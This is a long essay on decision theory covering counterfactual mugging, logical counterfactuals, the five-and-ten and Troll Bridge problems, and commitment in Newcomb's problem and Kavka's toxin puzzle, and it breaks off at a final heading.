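Two defences of taking Left in Bomb do not work here. A follower of UDT cannot say that she will almost never have to pay, because the coin lands tails half the time. Nor can she say that her policy makes the situation unlikely, because it has no influence on the coin. She also learns nothing from seeing tails about whether she will pay. Both sides can agree that she is able to hand over the $10 or keep it, and that the coin would have landed tails either way. They disagree only about whether she should still care about a prize she might have won.

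### Reasons to pay

One argument for paying is based on how the agent would feel if the coin had landed heads. Omega would tell her that he was withholding a million dollars because he had worked out that she would refuse to pay $10 on tails, and she would wish she were the kind of person who pays. A commenter on Nesov's post argues that anyone who wants to be the kind of person who does something in a given situation had better do it when that situation arises. This is a good argument for acquiring the habit, but an agent who has already seen tails can reply that she would now rather be the kind of person who keeps the $10.

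Another comment on the post compares the case to a lottery with two tickets left, one of which will win $10,000. While a man is out, his neighbour spends $100 on one of them for him, and it loses. Most people would probably agree he should repay her, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when she bought it. But the neighbour spent her own money and will go on living next door to the man, whereas Omega spent nothing on the agent and the two will never meet again.

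The agent might also wonder whether she is real. To decide what to do when the coin lands heads, Omega may simulate her being told that it landed tails. If she is in that simulation, paying will win the real agent a million dollars. Let *s* be the probability that she is in the simulation, and suppose that she cares about the real agent's money. Paying is then worth *s* × $1,000,000 − (1 − *s*) × $10, which is positive if *s* is above about one in 100,000.

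This argument favors paying because paying might actually produce the prize, so it does not show that the agent should care about a prize that nobody will receive. It can also lead to a bad policy. Suppose Omega asks for $101 on tails, offers $100 on heads, and runs two simulations whenever the coin lands heads. If the agent thinks she is twice as likely to be simulated as real, paying seems to be worth ⅔ × $100 − ⅓ × $101, or $33. But a policy of paying loses an average of 50 cents per toss.

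LessWrong's entry on the problem mentions a symmetrical version, which Chris Leong and a commenter called Cousin_it suggested independently. Omega asks for $10 whichever way the coin lands, and gives the agent a million dollars if he predicts that she would have paid had it landed the other way. People who would pay in both cases end up with $999,990, and people who would refuse in both get nothing. An agent who ignores what she would have done in the other case therefore does badly however the coin lands. But a follower of EDT will also pay if her choice now is good evidence of what she would have done in the other case. She pays because she expects to receive the million, so the example does not show that she should pay in Nesov's original case.

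### Reasons to refuse

The simplest reason to refuse is that paying achieves nothing. The million dollars was available only if the coin landed heads, and it did not. Someone who refuses can admit that she would have lost the prize if it had, and say that this no longer matters.

According to LessWrong, people generally agree that an agent who can commit herself in advance should do so, and disagree only about what she should do if she did not. Nesov's agent could not commit in advance because she did not know about the game. A one-boxer in Newcomb's problem can say that, by acting as if she had been committed all along, she discovers that she was and that the box contains a million dollars. But an agent who refuses to pay Omega discovers that she was never committed to paying, and saves $10.

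*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the 0.5 in the calculation comes from. The agent now knows how the coin landed, so her probability for heads is zero. A follower of UDT can answer that the 0.5 comes from the beliefs she would have had before Omega told her the result. A critic will still ask why she should act on beliefs she has since corrected.

The earlier beliefs may not support paying either. A commenter on Nesov's post invents a second predictor, No-mega, who gives money to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose that he pays $1,000,000, and let *p* be the probability that the agent will meet No-mega instead of Omega. Before she meets either of them, the two policies are worth:

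- Pay Omega if asked: (1 − *p*) × $499,995
- Refuse Omega if asked: *p* × $1,000,000

Paying is the better policy only if *p* is below about one third. Nesov replied that an agent can commit herself to paying in exactly the situation he described. But No-mega rewards her for what she would do in that same situation, so the difficulty remains. A follower of UDT could reasonably say that she has just met Omega and has no evidence that No-mega exists. But if she gives Omega more weight because she has met him, she needs to explain why she doesn't also give tails more weight after seeing it.

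Carlsmith thinks this problem is serious for every theory that judges policies from an earlier point of view. He asks how far back an agent should go. As a child she may have belonged to a religion that she now rejects, and she has no obvious reason to follow the policies she would have chosen then. She may also never have been in the state of mind these theories require, in which she knows about Omega's offer but not how the coin landed.

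In Carlsmith's version of the case, Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is odd, he asks the agent for $1,000. If it is even, he gives her $1,000,000, provided he predicts she would have paid had it been odd. The digit is odd. Paying looks like a good policy to someone who does not know the digit and considers odd and even equally likely. But the digit could not have been even, so it was mathematically impossible for the agent to win the million.

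## Reasoning about acts that one's own source code will not produce

Mathematics fixes the acts of a deterministic program just as it fixes the digits of pi. To illustrate the difficulty of reasoning about acts a program will not produce, the researcher Jessica Taylor describes a robot that reads its own source code, A. The robot believes it can do either X or Y, and does X. Later it runs A on everything it observed before the decision, and A returns X.

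The robot still wants to say that it could have done Y. Taylor works out what this would require:

1. If the robot could have done Y, it does Y in some possible world with the same laws of physics.
2. In that world it has made the same observations, so it has read that its code is A.
3. A must therefore return Y there, given those observations.
4. But A returns X given those observations, and a fixed computation cannot return anything else.

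Such a world contradicts itself, so "if I had done Y, I would have been richer" is a logical counterfactual, meaning that it supposes something logically impossible. Taylor thinks nobody has given a good account of logical counterfactuals, and she doubts that anyone could, since reasoning about a contradictory world eventually reaches the contradiction.

The robot could give up its belief about the past, but it would face the same problem before its next decision. To choose X for a reason, it has to work out how good Y would be, and only one of the two is consistent with its code. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, argue that a decision theory for intelligent agents embedded in their environments therefore needs logical counterfactuals. They discuss two attempts to formalise these counterfactuals, one using graphs and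 the other using proof searches. *Operationalizing FDT* also uses a graph, and defines a "logical do-operator" by analogy with Pearl's. Taylor proposes two ways to do without logical counterfactuals.

### Choosing while ignorant of one's act

One of Taylor's proposals, counterfactual nonrealism, holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had done Y. But while the robot is deciding, both acts are possible as far as it knows, and it can compare them using material conditionals. A material conditional, "if P, then Q", is false only when P is true and Q is false. The robot works out conditionals such as "if I do X, I will get $10" and picks the act with the best guaranteed result.

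In a version that Taylor developed in more detail, an agent in a twin prisoner's dilemma believes that it runs on one of two identical computers. It believes that its own computer, C, will do whatever the agent does, and that the other computer will do whatever C does. It therefore expects both computers to cooperate if it cooperates and to defect if it defects. So it cooperates, without having to imagine one program returning two outputs. Similar reasoning leads it to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

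A critic objected that an agent is not free if a predictor can work out its act in advance. Taylor replied that the agent can never try to do something and find that C stops it, because C does whatever the agent does. She thinks that whether an act is already settled depends on one's standpoint, much as speed depends on a frame of reference. The critic answered that physics makes only some quantities relative, and that nothing in it makes determinism relative. This is a fair reply, but the agent may not need a claim as strong as Taylor's, because its calculation requires only that it does not yet know what it will do.

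Taylor pairs this account with timeless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT, because the agent considers all its observations and then asks what its act implies. She sees the main drawback as a kind of relativism. Once the robot has run A and knows that it did X, "if I did Y, I got a million" and "if I did Y, I got nothing" are both true because it did not do Y. An observer who can run A beforehand is in this position from the start, so they cannot use such conditionals to judge whether the robot chose well. Under the theory, an agent also plans to pay in counterfactual mugging but refuses when the time comes.

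### If the robot had acted differently, it would have read different code

Taylor's other proposal is that an agent's source code depends on its policy. Many programs can implement the same policy, but each program can implement only one. So if the robot had done Y after reading its code, its policy would have been different, and it would have read some other code, B, instead of A. On this account, the robot's mistake was to imagine a different act while assuming that it would still have read the same code.

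The mistake is natural because people usually assume that what an agent sees can depend on its earlier acts but not its later ones. Taylor drops this assumption. What the robot reads depends on its whole policy, including how it would respond to what it reads, just as an agent's policy affects what it sees in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

The proposal is close to Schwarz's suggestion that an agent should suppose she is a different kind of agent. On this proposal, the robot could have done Y, but only if it had been running a different program. This contradicts claim (b), that each act is within an agent's power whatever decision procedure it runs.

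Taylor pairs this account with UDT because the agent is comparing whole policies. She previously favoured nonrealism but came to prefer policy-dependent code because it avoids the relativism and the change of mind in counterfactual mugging. She admits that it makes decision problems harder to analyse, because acts no longer lead to observations in the usual order. She does not consider the theory well worked out but thinks it is more promising than logical counterfactuals because it does not begin with a contradiction.

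### Why a program might take $5 instead of $10

Nonrealism relies on an agent not knowing what it will do, but a program that can reason about its own code may find out too early. The standard example is the five-and-ten problem, in which a program that cares only about money chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill.

If the program is certain that it will take the $5, it cannot calculate the value of taking the $10 in the usual way. The probability of an outcome given an act is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the act, which here is zero divided by zero. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a worse problem, in which the program reaches a definite but wrong answer.

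Their program has access to its own code and to the code of its environment, which pays out whatever the program takes. It follows these instructions:

- Spend a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take $5, I get *x*, and if I take $10, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10.
- On finding such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, take the $5.
- Otherwise, take the $10.

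If the program searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, though one would expect the search to fail and the program to take the $10.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. According to the theorem, if a system can prove "if there is a proof of *P*, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. If □*P* means that *P* is provable, the theorem is written □(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*.

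Let *P* be the statement "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get nothing". The argument runs:

1. Suppose that there is a proof of *P*.
2. The program will eventually find it. Since 5 is greater than 0, it will take the $5.
3. It will then get $5, so the first half of *P* is true.
4. It will not take the $10, so the second half of *P* is also true. A material conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false.
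5. Therefore, if there is a proof of *P*, *P* is true.
6. The program's formal system can carry out steps 1 to 5. By Löb's theorem, it can also prove *P*.

The program finds the proof and takes the $5. It has made no logical error, but "if I take $10, I get nothing" is true only because the program does not take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* compares the program's instructions to the rule "if I can prove I will take $5, then I'll take $5". A program that follows this rule will take the $5 by Löb's theorem, even though being able to prove that it will do something is no reason to do it.

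Giving the program more time to think does not help, because the extra time lets it find the spurious proof. Searching for short proofs first and acting on the results works in the simple case, because it is easy to prove that taking the $10 bill pays $10. But if the environment's code is complicated enough, the spurious proof may be shorter than the proof that works through that code.

Making an agent uncertain about its own act often fails too. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path. It reasons that a cosmic ray could damage its circuits and send it right, but that it would then be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. If the agent always goes left because of this reasoning, its uncertainty has not given it a sensible view of the right-hand path.

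People do not seem to have this problem. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may think that she would have to be blind to take the $5, but this odd thought does no harm because she takes the better bill anyway. The program reasons in the same way about taking the $10, and so it takes the $5.

One of Taylor's readers suggested that the problem is specific to programs that use "if" in the logician's sense where they need a counterfactual, and that most other designs would avoid it. Taylor answered that EDT also has a version of the problem, since an agent who is certain of taking the $5 cannot assign a value to taking the $10. She concedes that her own nonrealist theory is open to spurious proofs, but argues that policy-dependent code is not. The robot cannot learn from a proof that A returns "$5" what it would get by taking the $10, because it believes that in that case its code would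 not be A.

### Two ways to keep every act open

Programmers can prevent a program from ruling out its own options. One method is the "chicken rule", under which a program that proves it will not perform an act immediately performs that act. If the program's formal system proves only true statements, the program can never find such a proof, because performing the act would make the conclusion false.

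In the five-and-ten problem, the program can easily prove "if I take $10, I get $10" from the environment's code. Suppose it could also prove "if I take $10, I get nothing". Together these imply that it will not take the $10, because it cannot get two different amounts. The chicken rule would then make it take the $10, so its proof system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore cannot prove the second statement, and the program uses the correct payoffs. Benson-Tilsen (2014) credits Vladimir Slepnev with a precise model of UDT as a program of this general kind, which looks for a proof of what each act would pay and takes the act that pays most. The model assumes that the program can consult an oracle to avoid searching forever.

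A program that learns from experience can use random exploration instead, taking each act with some small probability. After enough rounds of the five-and-ten problem, it will have taken the $10 bill and received $10. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes exploration as the counterpart of the chicken rule for agents that reason with probabilities. Exploration works only if the program cannot tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

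The chicken rule and exploration both write part of the free-choice premise into the program's code. The chicken rule ensures that the program can never prove it will not perform any given act. Levi thought that deliberators must regard each option as a serious possibility, and the rule gives a program something similar. But the program still takes the $10 every time, and an engineer who has read its code can predict this. Exploration goes further, because the program performs each act from time to time.

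The drawback of exploration is that an act can have different results when it is random. Demski and Garrabrant describe an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read her source code. The interviewer might overlook a tiny chance of a random theft, so stealing could look profitable to the applicant whenever she explores it. She would not get the job if she normally stole. The same thing could happen in repeated Newcomb problems if the predictor foresees a program's normal choices but not its random ones. A program that usually takes one box would find $1,001,000 whenever it randomly took both. It would learn what two-boxing pays when the prediction stays the same, which is claim (c), but it would no longer get that amount once it took both boxes regularly.

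The chicken rule has a similar weakness. A program that normally takes the $10 might take the $5 only if it had proved that it wouldn't. So when it considers taking the $5, it may have to assume that its reasoning has gone wrong. An environment that punishes faulty reasoning can exploit this.

### The troll under the bridge

Demski describes such an environment in *Troll Bridge* and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or take another route, which is worth 0. A troll under the bridge blows it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, and the agent then gets −10.

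In one version, the agent has probabilities for its own acts and is certain of everything it can prove. It follows these rules:

- If the probability of crossing is zero, cross.
- If the probability of not crossing is zero, do not cross.
- Otherwise, choose the act with the higher expected value, and do not cross if they are equal.

The first two rules are a probabilistic form of the chicken rule. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first one. The agent can then reason as follows, where *P* is "if I cross, I get −10":

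1. Suppose that there is a proof of *P*, and that I cross.
2. I am certain of whatever I can prove, so I expect −10 from crossing and 0 from not crossing. I cannot have crossed because it had the higher expected value.
3. So I crossed because my probability of crossing was zero, and the troll blew up the bridge.
4. Therefore, if there is a proof of *P*, *P* is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, *P* is provable.

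The agent becomes certain that crossing will destroy the bridge, so it does not cross. If it had crossed because it expected to gain, the troll would have left the bridge standing.

The agent refuses to cross whatever the odds of an explosion, and it would still refuse if an explosion lost it only 0.000001. Caution about being unable to prove its own logic consistent does not explain this, because a cautious agent would weigh the risk. If it thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that it would cross for a dumb reason, it would value crossing at 9.99998. Demski compares the agent, which treats crossing as a symptom of its own insanity, to someone who avoids smoking because smoking would be evidence of a lesion.

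Random exploration does not solve the problem either. A troll could also count a random crossing as crossing for a dumb reason, and a similar proof would then work. Demski says a learning agent might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on each ordinary crossing, then stop when it discovers the proof. An agent that learned from experience without logical reasoning could keep crossing, provided it expected crossing to be good from the start.

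A commenter thought the agent's reasoning could be sane, at least in the version where it acts only on proofs. The agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing is safe, which requires proving that its own logic is consistent. But a system that can prove its own consistency is inconsistent, so the troll would blow up the bridge. Demski replied that an agent should work out what an act would lead to before deciding that only a lunatic would do it. A chess player who assumes that she would make a certain move only if she were mad, and would therefore play badly afterwards, may reject a good move for that reason alone.

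The chicken rule prevents one kind of bad proof but makes another possible. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski suggests dropping both the rule and forced exploration, which would sooner or later make an agent press a button that destroys the world. His agent makes one estimate of what would happen if it crossed and another of what to expect on learning that it crosses. The two should agree in practice, because otherwise someone could offer the agent a set of bets on which it is sure to lose, but they need not agree in every hypothetical. Even if the agent proved that crossing leads to −10, it could still estimate that it would get 10 if it crossed, and so it could cross for a good reason. Step 3 of the argument then fails, so the argument no longer proves that crossing leads to −10. Demski had not yet worked out a theory that behaves this way.

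### How different the world with different code might be

Policy-dependent code does not need the chicken rule, but Demski raised a different objection in a comment to Taylor in April 2020. Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between left and right, and left always pays $10. Its code will go left. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a world in which its code goes right despite everything it has learned. The most probable such world might be very different from the real one, and going right might pay $100 there. The robot would then go right, even though the payoff in that world is no evidence of what it would actually receive.

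Demski gave a more specific version of the worry, using programs with built-in exceptions. One goes right on some round after the tenth, another after the hundredth, and so on. Suppose that one in ten of the worlds with such programs offers rewards far above anything available in the real world. He suspected that by about the tenth round, the robot would take going right as evidence that it was in one of these high-reward worlds. It would keep making exceptions and might never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time. He admitted that this outcome was far from obvious.

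Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals have the same problem in a worse form. If a robot built to maximise its reward goes right, then either going right maximises the reward, or the robot is maximising something else, or it is not a maximiser. Logical counterfactuals hold the code fixed, so the robot must accept the first explanation, which she considered the strangest of the three when left is obviously better. She conceded that the other two could also lead to odd results. She compared her theory to EDT because both treat an act as evidence of what sort of agent one is. Demski found her approach more plausible after this exchange but still expected it to fail.

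Taylor's reply shows that supposing the same code has a different output is no safer, but not that the robot can trust its estimates of worlds where its code is different. Another commenter proposed that the robot imagine running a program exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepted this as one way of filling in her theory. It would keep the payoffs close to the real ones, but only if the robot could also keep unchanged whatever led the programmers to write A. On Taylor's account, the difference in code extends back to the programmers, and eventually to different laws, initial conditions or random events. Lewis stops a similar regress with a small miracle shortly before the act, and Taylor would need to say where hers stops.

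### Discovering which world is actual

*Decisions are not about changing the world* avoids these questions by denying that an agent's decision selects which of several possible worlds becomes actual. The post compares an agent to a passenger who watches the landscape go by and mistakes good guesses about the route for steering. On this view, a world in which the twins in the twin prisoner's dilemma choose differently is as impossible as one in which 1 equals 2. By deciding, the twins find out whether they live in a world where both cooperate or one where both defect.

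This removes the need for logical counterfactuals, since no world on the list has A returning anything but its actual output. It also gives a sensible answer in a problem that resembles the five-and-ten. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then has to pay $1,000 for a check-up. If she is sure that she will take the $1, she may conclude that only a cosmic ray could make her take the $100, which would leave her $900 worse off. The post instead lists the worlds according to what she tries to take. If *p* is the probability of a cosmic ray, the averages are:

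- Trying to take $100: $100 − $1,099*p*
- Trying to take $1: $1 − $901*p*

Trying for $100 is better whenever *p* is below one half.

But the list includes worlds in which she tries to take the $100, and an agent who is certain that she won't has ruled these out. The post can include them because it describes the problem from outside. Demski and Garrabrant make a related point about the five-and-ten problem. Someone who writes the problem down can replace a bad program with a better one, because the description already separates the program from its surroundings. The program cannot view itself from outside in this way. If it proves that it will take the $5, it goes wrong by correctly discovering which world it is in.

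A commenter objected that real cars have steering wheels, and that people talk about what a driverless car "decided" before a crash. The post's reply is that agents behave as if they were choosing because their algorithms make them do so. This may be true, but it doesn't settle which algorithm to build. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* observes that anyone who compares decision theories is asking a counterfactual question, since a physical agent's software determines what it does. One could ask what would happen if a miracle overrode the software at the moment of choice, or if the software had been different, and the two answers may favour different theories.

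### Caring about worlds that could not exist

If only one world is actual, it is not obvious why an agent should care how her policy would have done in others. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that defenders of FDT owe an answer. Its example is a near-perfect predictor who threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret unless the agent pays him $100. Making the threat costs him a little, and he would not have made it without predicting that she would pay. FDT tells her to refuse, even though he has already made the threat. The post finds three ways to make sense of this:

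- Other branches of reality exist, and her refusal prevents the threat there.
- Her refusal makes the present situation impossible, so that something else happened instead.
- She is an abstract computation, and what it returns determines whether the threat occurs in the physical world.

The author sympathizes with these ideas but considers them all metaphysical claims that defenders of FDT should state openly. Several commenters disagreed. One said that an agent can judge acts by whether they belong to the most successful strategy without believing in other realities. In this commenter's view, an agent who considers a different strategy is modelling the reasoning of the predictor, who certainly exists. Another repeated Yudkowsky and Soares's point that CDT also compares acts that a deterministic agent will not perform. The author replied that a follower of CDT never imagines making her own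 present situation impossible.

Wei Dai commented that his first post on UDT had been explicit about its metaphysics, describing an agent as a program that cares about what happens in other programs or mathematical structures. If all possible worlds exist, an agent has a reason not to ignore the ones she does not observe. It is much harder to say why she should be updateless about logic, judging policies as she would have before she learned some mathematical fact, such as the digit of pi in Carlsmith's version of counterfactual mugging. Wei Dai thought it made no sense to suppose that all impossible worlds exist too. He added that agents using early versions of UDT do take logical facts into account as they learn them, and that he was not satisfied with his attempt to change this.

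The post suggested treating the discovery of a mathematical fact like any other experience. An agent who seems to have worked out that the digit is odd might be a deluded copy of herself, and in the real world the digit might be even. She could then pay for the sake of the world where the digit is even, since that world would still be possible.

In response, a commenter quoted an argument by Martín Soto. Omega can find out how an agent would respond to a different coin toss by running her program with a different observation, without contradiction. But if he tells the program that an odd digit of pi is even, it can calculate the digit and detect the falsehood. To prevent this, he has to falsify the part of its reasoning that does the calculation, and there is no principled way to identify that part.

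The author answered that some part of the program must be calculating the digit, so the difficulty was technical, not metaphysical, though he later withdrew some of his wording. The value of a policy of paying may still depend on how the difficulty is resolved. If Omega falsifies only the final answer, the program can check its working and refuse to pay. If he falsifies the working too, he has to decide how much of the rest of arithmetic to change.

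## Commitment, timing and who can follow advice about policies

An agent who could choose her policy before Omega tossed his coin would choose to pay if asked. By the time he asks, she can choose only an act. Advice about policies is useful to an engineer writing a program and to an agent who can bind herself in advance. It is less clear what an agent already in the dilemma can do with it.

### What each of them can still change

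As in MacAskill's bomb case, an engineer who writes a program before the predictor makes its forecast influences both what the program does and what the predictor puts in the box. An agent who binds herself to a choice before the predictor scans her brain has the same influence, but one who reaches the boxes without having done so can influence only which boxes she takes.

| | Can still influence | Best choice by its causal effects |
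|---|---|---|
| Engineer, before the forecast | The program's act and the forecast | Write a program that takes one box |
| Agent who can bind herself, before the forecast | Her later act and the forecast | Bind herself to one box |
| Uncommitted agent at the boxes | Her act | Take both boxes |

A follower of CDT can accept every row. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and would notice any commitment she made. Before the scan, she should pay up to $979,000 for a device that stops her from taking both boxes, because a one-boxer's expected payoff is that much higher than a two-boxer's. After the scan, she should pay up to $1,000 to have the device removed.

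The engineer's task is harder than the table suggests, because one program may meet many predictors. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds a woman dying in the desert. He will take her to the city only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive, and he cannot force her to pay. A program that would pay gets rescued, but a driver who predicts this also has a reason to strand it so that he can sell it a rescue. If the program cannot tell the two kinds of driver apart, the best design depends on how common each kind is.

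No program does best with every predictor, either. Suppose a being called Alpha rewards only programs that pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and punishes those that reach the same choice by other reasoning. An engineer who expects to meet Alpha should build a program that chooses alphabetically. One defender of FDT accepts this but still calls that program irrational, so even a supporter can distinguish the most useful program from the most rational one.

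The same defender rejects a popular summary of FDT, that it is CDT applied to the choice of source code, because FDT holds the program fixed and varies only its output. The summary also leads to a regress, since an agent that chose its own code would need some earlier code to make the choice.

### Newcomb's problem as a problem of time consistency

The economist Basil Halperin argues in *Newcomb’s problem is just a standard time consistency problem* that the answer to "one box or two?" depends on when the agent is deciding. He thinks she should commit to one box beforehand if she can, but should take both if she reaches the boxes without having committed. People have a time consistency problem whenever they want their future selves to do something that those selves will not want to do, as when Halperin wants his future self to eat only half a cookie but expects to eat the whole thing.

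His main example is a central bank that wants the public to expect low inflation. Once businesses and workers have set prices and wages on that expectation, the bank can boost employment for a while by letting inflation rise. If the public foresees this and expects high inflation, the bank does better to allow it than to cause a recession by keeping inflation low.

| | Public expects low inflation | Public expects high inflation |
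|---|---|---|
| Keep inflation low | Second best | Worst |
| Let inflation rise | Best | Third best |

The bank ranks these outcomes exactly as Newcomb's agent ranks hers, with low inflation corresponding to one-boxing. Halperin credits a 1982 paper by Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter with first noticing the match. Economists have analysed the bank's problem since the 1970s without inventing a new decision theory, and he thinks philosophers don't need one either. He thinks it is futile to look for a theory that never produces time consistency problems, and would prefer to design rules and incentives that make the best overall choice attractive when the agent has to choose.

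The comparison explains why a sensible person might give both answers, but Halperin's account of the second is partly misleading. He writes that two-boxers leave with more money when the agent decides on the spot. They leave with more than they would have if they had taken only one of the same two boxes, which is claim (c). If the predictor is accurate, they still leave with less than one-boxers do.

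Timing also explains less than it seems to. Suppose the predictor scans the agent, waits until she has chosen, and then runs his calculation on the scan without looking at her choice. The delay does not change the forecast, because the calculation gives the same result whenever he runs it. Followers of CDT still take both boxes, because the choice does not cause the result even though it comes first. Halperin could reply that the scan is the event that matters, and that the agent could have committed herself before it.

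That reply does not cover every case. Halperin suggests, with some hesitation, that the twin prisoner's dilemma is also a time consistency problem, because an agent would want to commit to cooperating before someone copied her. But two programmers who never met could write the same function by chance. No single agent ever existed that could have committed both programs to cooperating, yet FDT and CDT disagree about whether the programs should cooperate.

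### Whether FDT relies on a commitment nobody made

Halperin also suspects that some arguments for new decision theories assume commitment. In program equilibrium, players submit programs that can read each other's code, and some of these programs cooperate. Halperin points out that a player cannot change her program after submitting it. If she could rewrite it once the other player had read it, she would again be tempted to defect. He makes a similar complaint about Nate Soares's explanation of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent's algorithm yesterday determines what she does today.

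One reader replied that the assumption is true of some agents, such as programs that can modify their own source code. The assumption is reasonable for a program that nobody can alter between the forecast and the choice, but a person at the boxes can still change her mind.

A critic of FDT made the same point in an online discussion by asking how anyone becomes an agent who follows FDT. An agent could bind herself to it before the forecast, or she could have followed it all along. Most people can rule out having always followed it, and Newcomb's problem doesn't mention any opportunity to bind oneself beforehand. Saying "I commit" doesn't bind anyone. The critic added that an agent who had really bound herself would have no decision left to make.

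Defenders reply that a follower of UDT acts as if she had already made every commitment worth making, including those she had no chance to make. She doesn't need to have committed earlier, because the predictor foresaw her choice and the reasoning that now leads to it. FDT also doesn't add "commit" to the list of options. It recommends an ordinary act, such as leaving the $1,000 on the table, and at any given moment she either follows that advice or doesn't.

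This answers the charge that FDT needs a hidden event in the agent's past. But she will find the million only if the predictor's scan of her brain already showed that she would reason this way. An engineer can give a program that disposition. A person may get it from her upbringing or from arguments she has heard, but if she lacked it when she was scanned, she cannot acquire it in time. The critic is therefore right that reading about FDT at the boxes cannot turn an agent into someone the predictor would have rewarded. At most, it may reveal that she already was one, if the predictor foresaw that the argument would convince her.

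### An intention that freedom makes impossible

Halperin advises his readers to commit to one-boxing immediately, in case they ever meet such a predictor. The philosopher Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle shows why this may be difficult. A billionaire offers a woman $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make her very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a reliable device detects the intention, the money will be in her account by morning, and she can keep it without drinking the toxin. She may not arrange any outside incentive, such as a bet that she would lose by not drinking.

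It looks like easy money, until she thinks about tomorrow:

1. By the afternoon, she will either have the money or not, and drinking will make no difference to that.
2. So she will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink.
3. She knows this tonight, so she expects that she will not drink.
4. She cannot sincerely intend to do something that she expects not to do, so she does not get the money.

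Kavka concluded that people cannot form an intention merely because they would benefit from having it. An intention depends on reasons for the intended act, and here all the benefits come from the intention itself. The woman has trouble forming the intention because she will be free to change her mind and can foresee that she will. Claim (a), that each act on the list is within her power, is true of her tomorrow afternoon, and this is partly why she doesn't win the million tonight.

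Newcomb's predictor rewards a forecast act instead of an intention, but anyone who tries to commit to one box just by resolving to take it has the same difficulty. She knows that she will later be able to take both and that, if she follows CDT, she will see a reason to. To keep the resolution, she has to change something else. She could lock the transparent box, so that two-boxing is no longer an option. Or she could adopt a moral code against breaking her resolutions, as Halperin suggests. She could then still take both boxes, but she would care about something besides the money.

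Schmidtz and Wright describe a less obvious method, in which she influences her own beliefs. Before the prediction, she insists that the opaque box be placed at the far end of an auditorium, on a magician's trapdoor. When the time comes to choose, she will be unsure whether her choice affects the contents. With a million dollars at stake, she will play safe and take one box, and a good predictor will foresee this. She never has to act against her own judgment, because she has made herself unsure how the game works.

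Some philosophers think a rational agent can do without such arrangements. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines arguments that such an agent can be resolute, which means carrying out a plan even though her present preferences oppose it. According to one family of arguments, it can be rational not to reconsider a decision once it is made. The woman would then drink the toxin because she had already decided to. According to another, an agent should judge ways of deliberating by their benefits and follow the best one, even when it leads to an act she would rather not perform.

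The second kind of argument is close to UDT. If the woman would pay $1,000 to avoid a day's illness, a policy of drinking is worth $999,000 to her and a policy of not drinking is worth nothing. A follower of UDT expects to drink, so she can sincerely intend to. She is free to change her mind, but this doesn't undermine her intention because she doesn't expect to do so. By the afternoon, though, the million will already be in her bank account, and a critic will ask what she gains by drinking the toxin.

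### Changing one's mind at the last moment

The ideal plan for Newcomb's problem would be to look like a one-boxer during the scan and then take both boxes. Viger and colleagues argue that a rational person cannot rely on this. Suppose a contestant sincerely convinces herself that she will take one box. Moments before choosing, she reasons that if she was convinced, the predictor must have been too, so the million is there and she can safely take both. But someone who will reason this way already differs from someone who won't, and the predictor is good at detecting the difference. If every contestant tried the trick, the predictor would still be right 99% of the time.

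They conclude that a decision is an extended process that begins no later than the predictor's interview and ends when the contestant takes the boxes. Her beliefs, desires and habits of reasoning unify the process. This is a friendly amendment to Spohn's later view, on which a rational agent has in effect already decided by the time of the interview. Spohn admitted that it sounds strange to say someone has decided a question she has never considered. On the amended view, the contestant is only at an early stage of her decision during the interview, and she may go back and forth several times before she takes the boxes.

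To show that the process matters, Viger and colleagues imagine that the contestant falls ill just before the show and a friend takes her place. Nobody has interviewed the friend, so her decision is unconnected to the forecast. They agree that the friend should take both boxes and hope that the contestant was a firm one-boxer. They fault the dominance argument for giving the contestant and her friend the same advice.

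A two-boxer can reply that the boxes hold the same money whoever opens them, and that an extra $1,000 is worth as much to the contestant as to her friend. Viger and colleagues themselves say that the final choice reveals what the contestant was already like, and that it neither puts the million in the box nor makes her a one-boxer. That explains why one-boxers are rich, but a two-boxer will say that a contestant doesn't earn money by revealing that she has a fortunate character.

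Their account also fits some versions of the problem better than others. If the predictor made his forecast long before the contestant was born, her decision cannot have begun by then. They reply that he must have foreseen a chain of causes that ends with her deliberation. But her rationality cannot unify events that happened before she existed, so in this version the argument relies on ordinary causal links rather than on the unity of a decision.

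Another of their examples is less successful. In it, opening the box with the $1,000 can release a trapdoor through which the million falls. They suspect that few two-boxers would open that box, even if someone had set the mechanism in advance according to a prediction. But opening the box can now cause the loss of the million, so a follower of CDT would leave the $1,000 alone if she thought the trapdoor had more than a one in a thousand chance of opening. She could still take both boxes in the original game.

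### FDT as a theory of commitment

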